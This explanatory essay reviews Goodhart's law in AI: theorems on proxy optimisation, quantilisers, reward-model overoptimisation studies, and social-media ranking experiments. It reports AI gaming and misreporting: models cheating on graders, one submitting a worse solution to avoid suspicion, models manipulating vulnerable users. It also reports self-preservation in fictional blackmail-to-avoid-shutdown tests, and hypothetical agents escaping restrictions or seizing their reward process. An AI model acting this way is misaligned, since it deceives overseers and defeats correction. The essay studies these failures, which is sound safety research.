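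Designers could also avoid purely consequentialist objectives by scoring the agent's actions directly, for example by training it to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues accept that this avoids the problem they describe, but it gives up much of what makes advanced AI attractive. Designers who don't know how to cure cancer can still reward an agent for curing it, but they have no human cure for the agent to imitate.

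It is also unclear how far the theorem applies to today's AI systems. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. However, developers usually train a system on an objective for a limited time, then freeze its parameters and deploy it, so the deployed system is not explicitly optimising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might behave as though it were.

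Grace argues that a system could consistently behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable without searching for every strange way to raise profits. Grace calls such systems *weak pseudo-agents* and suspects that many buyers would prefer them, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

The assumption that arbitrary optimisation is nearly worthless also depends on the objective. An agent whose only aim is to win its current timed chess game would waste time gathering resources. A random objective might be similarly easy to satisfy, perhaps by looking at one particular pattern. The robot might then do no more harm than the one that fell over. But if its reward kept growing with time or resources, the robot would have a reason to take over its surroundings.

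### Fatal at some power, or at a power that AI will reach

Theorems about unlimited power can be true and still have little bearing on real AI systems. Kovarik and colleagues distinguish two often-conflated versions of what they call *Extinction-level Goodhart's Law*. The weak version is that almost any goal leads to human extinction if an agent pursues it to the extreme. A quantitative version would include an estimate of how much optimisation this takes and how that depends on the goal. Someone can accept the weak version and still doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough for it to matter. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether even the weak version is true.

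The railway example shows how different the two claims are. With the starting probabilities used above, a crash becomes as likely as both trains going straight when k reaches about 35. If the starting probability of a crash were one in a billion, k would have to reach about 196. The agent's value function is equally catastrophic in both cases. Nobody knows how to measure k for a real AI system.

Kovarik and colleagues also give a typical argument for the weak version. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, since it can take almost anything apart for resources. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on the same environment to survive.

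A powerful agent would find ways around the restrictions people put on it. For example, a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle might persuade someone outside to act for it, copy its program to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk.

Some of these steps do not involve hostile AI as defined here. An agent could use up what people need to live even if it did not oppose them. But Kovarik and colleagues add that people would probably object to the disruption, which could give the agent a reason to wipe them out first. An agent that acted on that reason would be hostile AI.

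They then ask what a mathematical model would have to include to test this argument. A model that tests whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves has to include the Moon's motion. Similarly, a model of extinction needs an outcome that represents extinction, and surroundings that the agent can take apart. It can't treat the things people care about as basic units, as it would if the agent could choose between buttons marked "help" and "harm". It must also give the agent some way to get around its restrictions. CoastRunners doesn't meet these requirements, even if a wrecked boat is counted as the captain's death.

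The models of Cross and colleagues and of Marklund and colleagues are also too simple for this purpose. They assign values directly to states or outcomes, and they include no people who could notice a problem and switch the agent off. They can therefore help assess whether optimisation lowers the goal (step 3), but not whether people lose the power to steer society (step 5).

A model with all the necessary features might be too complicated to solve. The alternative, experimenting with increasingly powerful AI, would be dangerous if the argument is right. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to show whether the risk is real, but they acknowledge that researchers could break the question into parts that simpler models can handle.

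### Using less than full power

If strong optimisation is dangerous, people could deliberately use less of it. Marklund and colleagues support this idea by proving a theorem they call *Goldilocks' Law*. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some amount of optimisation pressure, gives an expected true reward above V₀. The theorem requires only that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others in the real world.

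The limited agent in this theorem follows the same formula as the Boltzmann optimiser, and the railway table shows the same effect. But Goldilocks' Law establishes only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't provide a way to find them, and a tiny improvement over V₀ would satisfy it. Marklund and colleagues also note that limiting a system's capabilities reduces the good it can do.

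*New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduces a different kind of limit, which MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor devised. Her example of the problem is an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor proposed replacing it with a *quantiliser*, which ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of choosing the highest-scoring action.

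Suppose a trader normally picks at random from 1,000 plans. Of these, 999 are ordinary and earn $1,000, $2,000, and so on up to $999,000. The last plan earns $10 million by crashing the market.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a crash | Average profit without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 plans | 0.1% | $500,000 |
| At random from the top 100 | 1% | $950,000 |
| At random from the top 10 | 10% | $995,000 |
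| The top plan only | 100% | None |

A quantiliser that picks from the top 100 plans earns nearly twice as much as the trader and causes a crash one time in a hundred. Picking from the top fraction q makes any plan at most 1/q times as likely as before. Dangerous plans that were rare to begin with therefore stay fairly rare, even if no one knows which plans are dangerous. The usual penalty on KL divergence doesn't limit how many times more likely a plan can become.

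The main drawback is that a quantiliser rarely chooses the best plan, even when that plan is harmless. If the last plan had been a cure for cancer instead of a market crash, a quantiliser picking at random from the top 100 would choose it only 1 per cent of the time.

Safety also depends on where the list of plans comes from and how often the agent chooses. Ordinary human plans may seldom be disastrous, but a list written by a very capable system might contain many disastrous plans. An agent that took a 1 per cent risk of a crash 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one, compared with about 10 per cent for the trader.

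Somebody also has to choose q. If a firm narrows the choice from the top 100 plans to the top 10, it earns about $45,000 more each time it avoids a crash, but the risk of a crash rises tenfold. The firm keeps all the extra profit, while most of the people who would lose money in a crash are not its shareholders. Grace expects the same problem with AI systems in general. Buyers have good reason to avoid systems whose side effects hurt them, but they will probably accept more aggressive optimisation than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

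## Experiments on trained AI systems

Experiments test whether optimising a proxy lowers performance on the goal in the systems people actually train, whereas a theorem can establish only that it may. Experimenters have to measure the goal as well as the proxy, which is difficult because people mostly use proxies when the goal is hard to measure. Many therefore choose a goal that a computer can score. More recent experiments also examine how training on a flawed proxy affects a system's motives, and so whether it could produce hostile AI.

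### A large model in place of human judges

Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers and then supplies the reward. Checking whether people still like the answers after heavy optimisation would take a huge number of new comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from about 90,000 of its comparisons and served as proxies.

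Gao and colleagues optimised each proxy by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured optimisation as the KL divergence from the starting model, in units called nats. For best-of-n sampling, a formula gives it directly:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With n = 64, the natural logarithm is 4.16 and the fraction is 0.98, so choosing the best of 64 answers uses about 3.17 nats. Because logarithms grow slowly, choosing the best of 60,000 uses only about 10 nats.

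In both cases the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

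The table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values.

| Answers to choose from | Optimisation in nats | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 0 |

With these values, best-of-n sampling is fairly safe, because nobody will generate 200 billion answers to one question. Reinforcement learning can optimise much further. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in settings such as summarising text, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. That figure is not directly comparable with the 10 nats in the table, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to produce the same improvement or the same damage.

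Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. This partly eases Gui and colleagues' concern about extrapolation, but it is only one formula in one setting. Gao and colleagues also caution that their curves may not hold for systems that can manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

These results support steps 2 and 3 of the argument, at least in the weaker sense that further optimisation destroys earlier gains. If the proxy's error were independent bell-curve noise, the gold score would keep rising, so something else must cause the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers may be better throughout a reward model's training data, so the model keeps rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

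Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the goal and found that the curve describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem.

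### The sponge and the pothole

Gao and colleagues print some of the answers that best-of-n sampling chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer chosen from 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The answer chosen from 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score, 0.90, but a lower gold score, −0.34. Scores for a single question are much more erratic than the averages, and the answer chosen from 30,000 did well on both measures. It described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity" and had a gold score of 0.55.

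The gold model therefore preferred the pothole to the sponge, which most people would not. The experiment measures how far one model drifts from another, and Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that the larger, gold model is itself only a proxy for what people want. Even human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match what they want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Christiano's argument depends largely on this gap between what people choose and what they want, which a gold model can't measure.

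Each task also ended after a single reply to a written prompt, and nothing in that reply could affect anyone's ability to reject the next one. We therefore can't infer from the curves, however steep they are, whether people would lose power.

### More comparisons and fresher ones

A better proxy delays the damage from over-optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy was a reward model trained on comparisons between answers, and a separate model, standing in for human judgement, gave each answer a "gold" score. As the reward model grew, there was a steady fall in β, the coefficient for how strongly further optimisation lowers the gold score. Training the reward model on more comparisons also generally improved the gold score once there were more than about 2,000 of them.

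The improvement from extra data is slow, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could deliver. The gain grew roughly as the square root of log M. If it were exactly proportional to that, this 500-fold increase in data would raise the gain by only about 40 per cent. Log M fits the results nearly as well, but M and its square root fit much worse.

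Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain. In a simplified model where true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ,

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the designers allow, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the second quantity is about 8.7, so allowing more than 8.7 nats cannot raise the limit.

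This explains why gains run out, but not why the gold score should fall. The limit holds however designers use the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues show that gains of roughly this size are achievable by constructing a proxy that always gives the best estimate the comparisons allow. For such a proxy, a higher score means a higher true reward on average, so strong optimisation would waste effort but not lower the true reward on average. If the gold score falls, the reward model must be overrating some answers by more than the limited data makes unavoidable. Better reward models could therefore, in principle, prevent the harm in step 3 without any more comparisons from people.

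Designers can also collect new comparisons as training proceeds. Gao and colleagues calculate what should happen if they divide a run of reinforcement learning into k equal stretches and train a new reward model for each. The curve becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k),

which puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. That is an encouraging answer to step 4, and it resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that people must revise a proxy often enough to keep up with the robot. But Gao and colleagues did not test it. They assume that α and β stay the same in every stretch, and they expect the formula to fail when the stretches become very short. It also takes for granted that people can judge the later answers as well as the earlier ones.

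### Sudden drops in more capable agents

Gao and colleagues found, reassuringly, that the gold score of a language model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of a model with 1.2 billion, although the larger model benefited less from optimisation. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) reported more worrying results in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxies for simulations of traffic, an epidemic and a diabetes patient, and for an Atari game, then trained agents of very different sizes on each proxy.

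In one traffic simulation, the goal was to keep commutes short and the proxy was average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, slightly slowing the traffic there. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. Suppose there are 20 cars and merging would slow all of them from 30 metres a second to 27. If one car stops and the others keep going at 30, the average speed is 28.5, which scores better. But the passengers in the stopped car never get to work, so the average commute becomes much longer.

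Five of the nine proxies led to lower true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly once agents passed some level of capability.

| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right considerations, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different considerations standing for the same goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, taken in only part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

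Nine cases are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern fits the earlier models, in which wrong weights often did less harm than omissions. The proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, so a high correlation again gave no protection.

Sudden drops matter for step 4 because people who watched only the smaller agents would have had little warning of them. The two findings about size are compatible. Gao and colleagues compared only two language models, both of which already wrote competent answers, whereas some of Pan and colleagues' larger networks found a strategy that the smaller ones had not.

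Not all of the five cases look like disasters. In the epidemic simulation, the larger agent imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which some people would call good public health policy. It counted as a failure because the true reward also included political cost, and the public might resent restrictions before seeing many people fall ill. The researchers had to define that "true" reward themselves, and others could reasonably reject it.

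### Reward hacking in the models of 2025 and 2026

Developers now train many models with rewards based on results that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests or a mathematical answer is right. These rewards seem harder to game than predictions of human preferences. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that such rewards are still proxies, because a check on the final result ignores how the model got there. A model can guess the answer and then make up reasoning to support it. An agent with access to its working environment may be able to change the tests.

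*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the clearest figures. For this study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The paper also cites Anthropic's measurements of a training run of its model Claude Opus 4.8.

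| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two saved versions of o3, on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking | Final actions aimed at the grader | 39–42% |
| The same versions and tasks | Written reasoning about the grader | 30–32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, in sampled training episodes | Internal signs of awareness of a grader that the model had not mentioned | About 5% |

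The grader here is the automated process that scores a model's output. The o3 tasks were designed to bring out cheating and the model had no safety training, so the o3 figures do not estimate how often a released product cheats. The Claude figure measures awareness, not misconduct.

Released models also cheat. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher cheating rate than for any other public model it had tried on the same agent set-up. In another case, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This attempt to avoid suspicion makes the cheating harder to dismiss as a harmless quirk of scoring.

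### Gaming a reward and seeking it

*Reward-seeking* is different from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), one of Højmark's co-authors, explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a reward-seeking model works out what will earn a high reward and acts accordingly. The boat hacked its reward without any idea of what a reward was. A coding model that considered cheating on its tests, decided that a grader would probably notice, and did the work properly would be seeking reward even though it behaved well.

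Unlike the boat, a reward-seeker has an aim that carries over from one task to the next. This brings it closer to hostile AI, to a degree that depends on why it seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek approval to protect some other objective, for instance by avoiding changes to themselves. The second kind is clearly hostile if it deceives people to do so. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two kinds.

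### Training a model to please its users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better feedback.

Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked 20 conversations at random would have about a two in three chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and average satisfaction would still look excellent.

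A person who did this would be a con artist, but training can produce the behaviour without any wish to harm anyone, because better ratings from a few users are enough to reinforce it. The result supports an important step in the argument, since the users who could have reported the fault are the ones who rate the system highly. However, the users were simulated and had no friends to warn them or regulator to complain to. The experiment therefore shows that training can find such a strategy, but not how long it would last among real people.

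### Whether cheating spreads

Cheating on a coding test is more alarming if it leads a model to misbehave elsewhere. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the original result, from Betley and colleagues in 2025, in which models learned to imitate examples of insecure code and went on to give malicious advice and assert that humans should be enslaved. Those models copied bad examples, so the result does not establish that optimising a proxy has the same effect.

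Later in 2025, an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues used a setup closer to ordinary training. It combined synthetic documents with reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic actually used, and it also found strong and consistent emergent misalignment. Højmark and colleagues interpret this as models learning to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

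The way developers describe the task makes a difference. In *inoculation prompting*, the training instructions present the exploit as acceptable, so a model that uses it is not disobeying them. The reward is unchanged, but the instructions are closer to what the grader rewards. According to Højmark and colleagues, this partly prevents the spread, though models can still generalise in undesirable ways. The partial success suggests that models learn from what cheating means in context as well as from the reward it brings.

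"Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting" reports a milder outcome. A model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone picked up context-specific tricks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments. It took easy routes to reward when available, but it did not become broadly malicious. If that is typical, a gameable proxy mainly produces systems that cut corners, which fits Christiano's Part I better than his Part II. The two studies may disagree because of the synthetic documents in the Anthropic study or because the models differ, but these results are not enough to tell which.

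### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Reward-seeking is hard to detect by watching a model, because a model that seeks the grader's approval and one that aims to do the task well will give the same answer whenever the grader wants the task done well. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether the models' behaviour changed as a result.

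They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set might imply that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another, while the other set reversed the two. The second preference is necessary because a well-meaning model that heard only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing. If R is the rate at which a model chooses style A, its leaning towards the grader is

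R(grader wants A, users want B) − R(grader wants B, users want A).

They first tried this on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom the model was trained to please each time. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but capable models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and choose whatever they think the testers want.

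On average across 14 coding evaluations, o3 favoured the grader more as its training went on. Its behaviour changed little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and the company's leadership. Højmark and colleagues then used a task that the model could finish only by breaking its promise to a supervisor to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
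|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the first condition, the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The late version was therefore acting against what it believed its developers wanted, and it often made this choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Its 87 per cent rate of breaking the promise was close to its rate before it had seen any of the documents. The documents changed its behaviour mainly by persuading it that honesty would be rewarded.

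A separate comparison used gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. On average, the ordinary version leaned towards the grader by 33 percentage points, and a version trained to hack its rewards leaned towards it by 86 points. Learning to cheat on one set of tasks seems to have made the model more attentive to graders in general.

This is probably the best evidence so far that training on proxies can teach a model a motive rather than just a mistake, but it is not evidence that the model wants to overpower anyone. The late version of o3 was as ready to be honest as to break promises, depending on which the grader rewarded, so whoever controls the grader still has a great deal of control over the model. The danger comes when the grader is wrong or absent. Højmark and colleagues add that, in the extreme, a reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process itself, which would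 plainly make it hostile AI.

Reward-seeking also makes the usual ways of correcting a model less effective. A model that does whatever its examiners reward will tend to pass their safety tests. If the developers find a fault and train against it, the model may learn only that this particular behaviour is penalised.

The finding may not hold for all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose makers published versions from before and after its training on checkable rewards. The study was a project for a training course, and a single failure to replicate doesn't show whether the cause is the model, the training or the method. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every such training run produces a reward-seeker.

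### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If the effect appears in some training runs and not in others, the variety of tasks could be one reason. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task in equal amounts. A trick that works on one kind can earn extra reward on only 1 per cent of the tasks, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards might help on all of them. Adding more kinds of task therefore weakens the pressure towards each trick but not towards the general habit.

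*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a simple mathematical model. In this model, enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to test such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and co-authors tested the framework on real training runs.

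When a model learns the wrong thing, the standard remedy is to train it on a wider range of tasks. This helps against a narrow trick like circling the lagoon, which earns nothing in any other game. But if variety does favour reward-seeking, wider training may make the problem worse in a model that has learned to look for the grader.

### Teaching reasons along with conduct

Good conduct can also spread from one setting to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22 per cent of the tests.

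Training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

A much smaller set of conversations did just as well, even though it was quite unlike the tests. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

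Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause of the original fault and concluded that their reward training had probably not taught the models to blackmail anyone. The safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so when the models had to act, they seemed to fall back on what they had learned from text earlier in training, including science fiction about rogue machines. If so, at least some behaviour that looks hostile does not come from optimising a proxy and should not count as evidence for the argument.

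In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two AI systems different documents about the values they were meant to have, then put both through identical alignment training. The systems could end up with different values. Knowing which behaviours developers rewarded is therefore not enough to predict what a system will care about, which leaves more room for good outcomes than the models with fixed objectives allow.

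But the experiments on Claude also contain a small case of Goodhart's law. When Anthropic trained a model directly on dilemmas like those in its test, the model's misconduct rate on the test fell, but it did no better on separate audits of its behaviour. The test had been a proxy for good conduct in general, and training on similar dilemmas made it less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Anthropic noticed the problem because it had kept other tests out of the training.

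## Evidence from recommendation feeds and chatbots in use

Companies that run social media feeds seldom have a separate check like the tests Anthropic kept out of its training. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) note in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that platforms rarely observe what users say they want to see, so they mostly rank posts by what users do. Billions of people use these feeds, and many of them also use chatbots trained partly on users' ratings. Feeds and chatbots are useful evidence on the early steps of the argument because they involve real optimisation and real people. But there is no agreed measure of the goal, and researchers outside the companies can usually change only what one user at a time sees.

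### How a feed turns attention into a score

There are far more posts than anyone can read, so ranking software scores them and shows the highest-scoring first. *Engagement ranking* bases the score on predictions of what the user will do. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of reaction to each post, such as reposting it, replying to it or staying on it for at least two minutes. TikTok's software reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. The software typically multiplies the probability of each reaction by a weight the company has chosen, then adds up the results.

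A company can therefore change what its feed favours by changing the weights. Facebook did this in 2018, when it announced that it would promote "meaningful social interactions". It wanted people to see more posts that started conversations among friends and family, and fewer videos and articles that they would scroll through passively. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported on in 2021, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a substantial comment 30.

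Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that you will like a friend's holiday photo and a 0.2 per cent chance that you will write a substantial comment on it. The photo scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.002 × 30 = 0.26. If an insulting post about a politician has a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of such a comment, it scores 0.35 and appears above the photo.

The score did not distinguish between quarrels and friendly chat in the comments. According to the same reporting, Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage, and political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative posts. Facebook had recognised that time on the site was a poor proxy and replaced it with one that seemed closer to the goal, but the replacement was also flawed.

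### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared engagement ranking with what users said about their own feeds. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers vary. Differences of about 0.2 usually count as small, and 0.5 as medium.

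| Question about the tweets | Ranked tweets compared with the newest |
|---|---|
| Does the author sound angry? | 0.47 higher |
| Is the author hostile to the other political side? | 0.24 higher |
| Do you feel better about the other side after reading it? | 0.17 lower |
| Do you want to see tweets like this? (all tweets) | 0.06 higher |
| Do you want to see tweets like this? (political tweets) | 0.18 lower |

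Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, but users liked the ranked feed only slightly better overall and liked its political content less. This supports step 2 of the argument, that strong optimisation separates the proxy from the goal. It supports step 3 only for political tweets, since users did not rate the whole feed as worse. They also said that the ranked tweets made them a little happier, as well as angrier and more anxious.

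Milli and colleagues then re-sorted about twenty tweets for each user by a different proxy, whether the user had said they wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side was about as common as before. People's stated wishes may be a better guide than their clicks to what they want for themselves, but they are a poor guide to what would help people in a divided country talk to each other. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem, although the researchers could not say from so few tweets what a platform with millions would find.

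### Switching the ranking off

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether turning off engagement ranking makes politics less nasty. During the 2020 US election, academics ran a large experiment with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and moved some consenting users of each platform to a feed that showed the newest posts first.

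These users spent substantially less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, so the company's ranking apparently had some benefits too. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in what people knew about politics, in their views on issues or in *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

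A companion experiment on Facebook showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, which supplied most of what active American users saw. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that this also reduced their exposure to uncivil posts and to sources that repeatedly spread misinformation, but did not make them measurably less polarised.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and about three quarters of the people in the study were using the ranked feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

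People who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their political views, which matches the result on Facebook, but people who moved the other way did. Of those who stayed on the chronological feed, 20 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 25 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed. In the first group, 33 per cent had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 41 per cent in the second.

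The difference seems to come from the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, which supplied 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent in the ranked one. People who had switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning the ranking off does not remove them.

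Gauthier and colleagues cannot rule out that people who deliberately chose a chronological feed react differently from those who never changed the default. It is also unclear how much of the political slant came from optimising engagement. They point out that such effects depend on what a platform's owner prefers, though an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing posts before Musk bought the company. If an owner wants a feed to lean one way and it does, the proxy has not failed, and the owner gains the influence that users lose.

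This result matters for step 4 because it suggests that correcting a proxy does not always undo the harm it did. On X, users' opinions stayed where they were after seven weeks without the ranking, because by then users had followed some of the accounts it had promoted.

### Ranking for something other than engagement

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept the ranked feed but changed what it favoured. They worked without X's help, writing a browser extension that reordered the feed as the page loaded. A language model scored political posts for eight kinds of hostile or anti-democratic content, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to working with the other party, and flagged any post that contained at least four.

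In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment. After a three-day baseline, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, the first group ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than people with an unchanged feed, and the second group 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties.

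Neither change significantly affected how long people spent on X or how often they reposted. In this sample, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile posts got no more than moderate political posts. A ranking could therefore spread hostile posts mainly because it spreads political posts, about a third of which were hostile in these users' feeds. The usual explanation, that feeds select outrage because it gets clicks, may be too simple.

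The largest experiment of this kind covered Facebook, Reddit and X. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, gave 9,386 people either the normal feeds or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative moved up posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and moved down insults and outrage. Another added news from reliable outlets of varied political leanings.

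On average, the alternative feeds narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mostly when the new feed added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Their well-being did not change, and even those who saw more news did no better on questions about the news. Here too, improving one thing people care about did not reliably improve the others.

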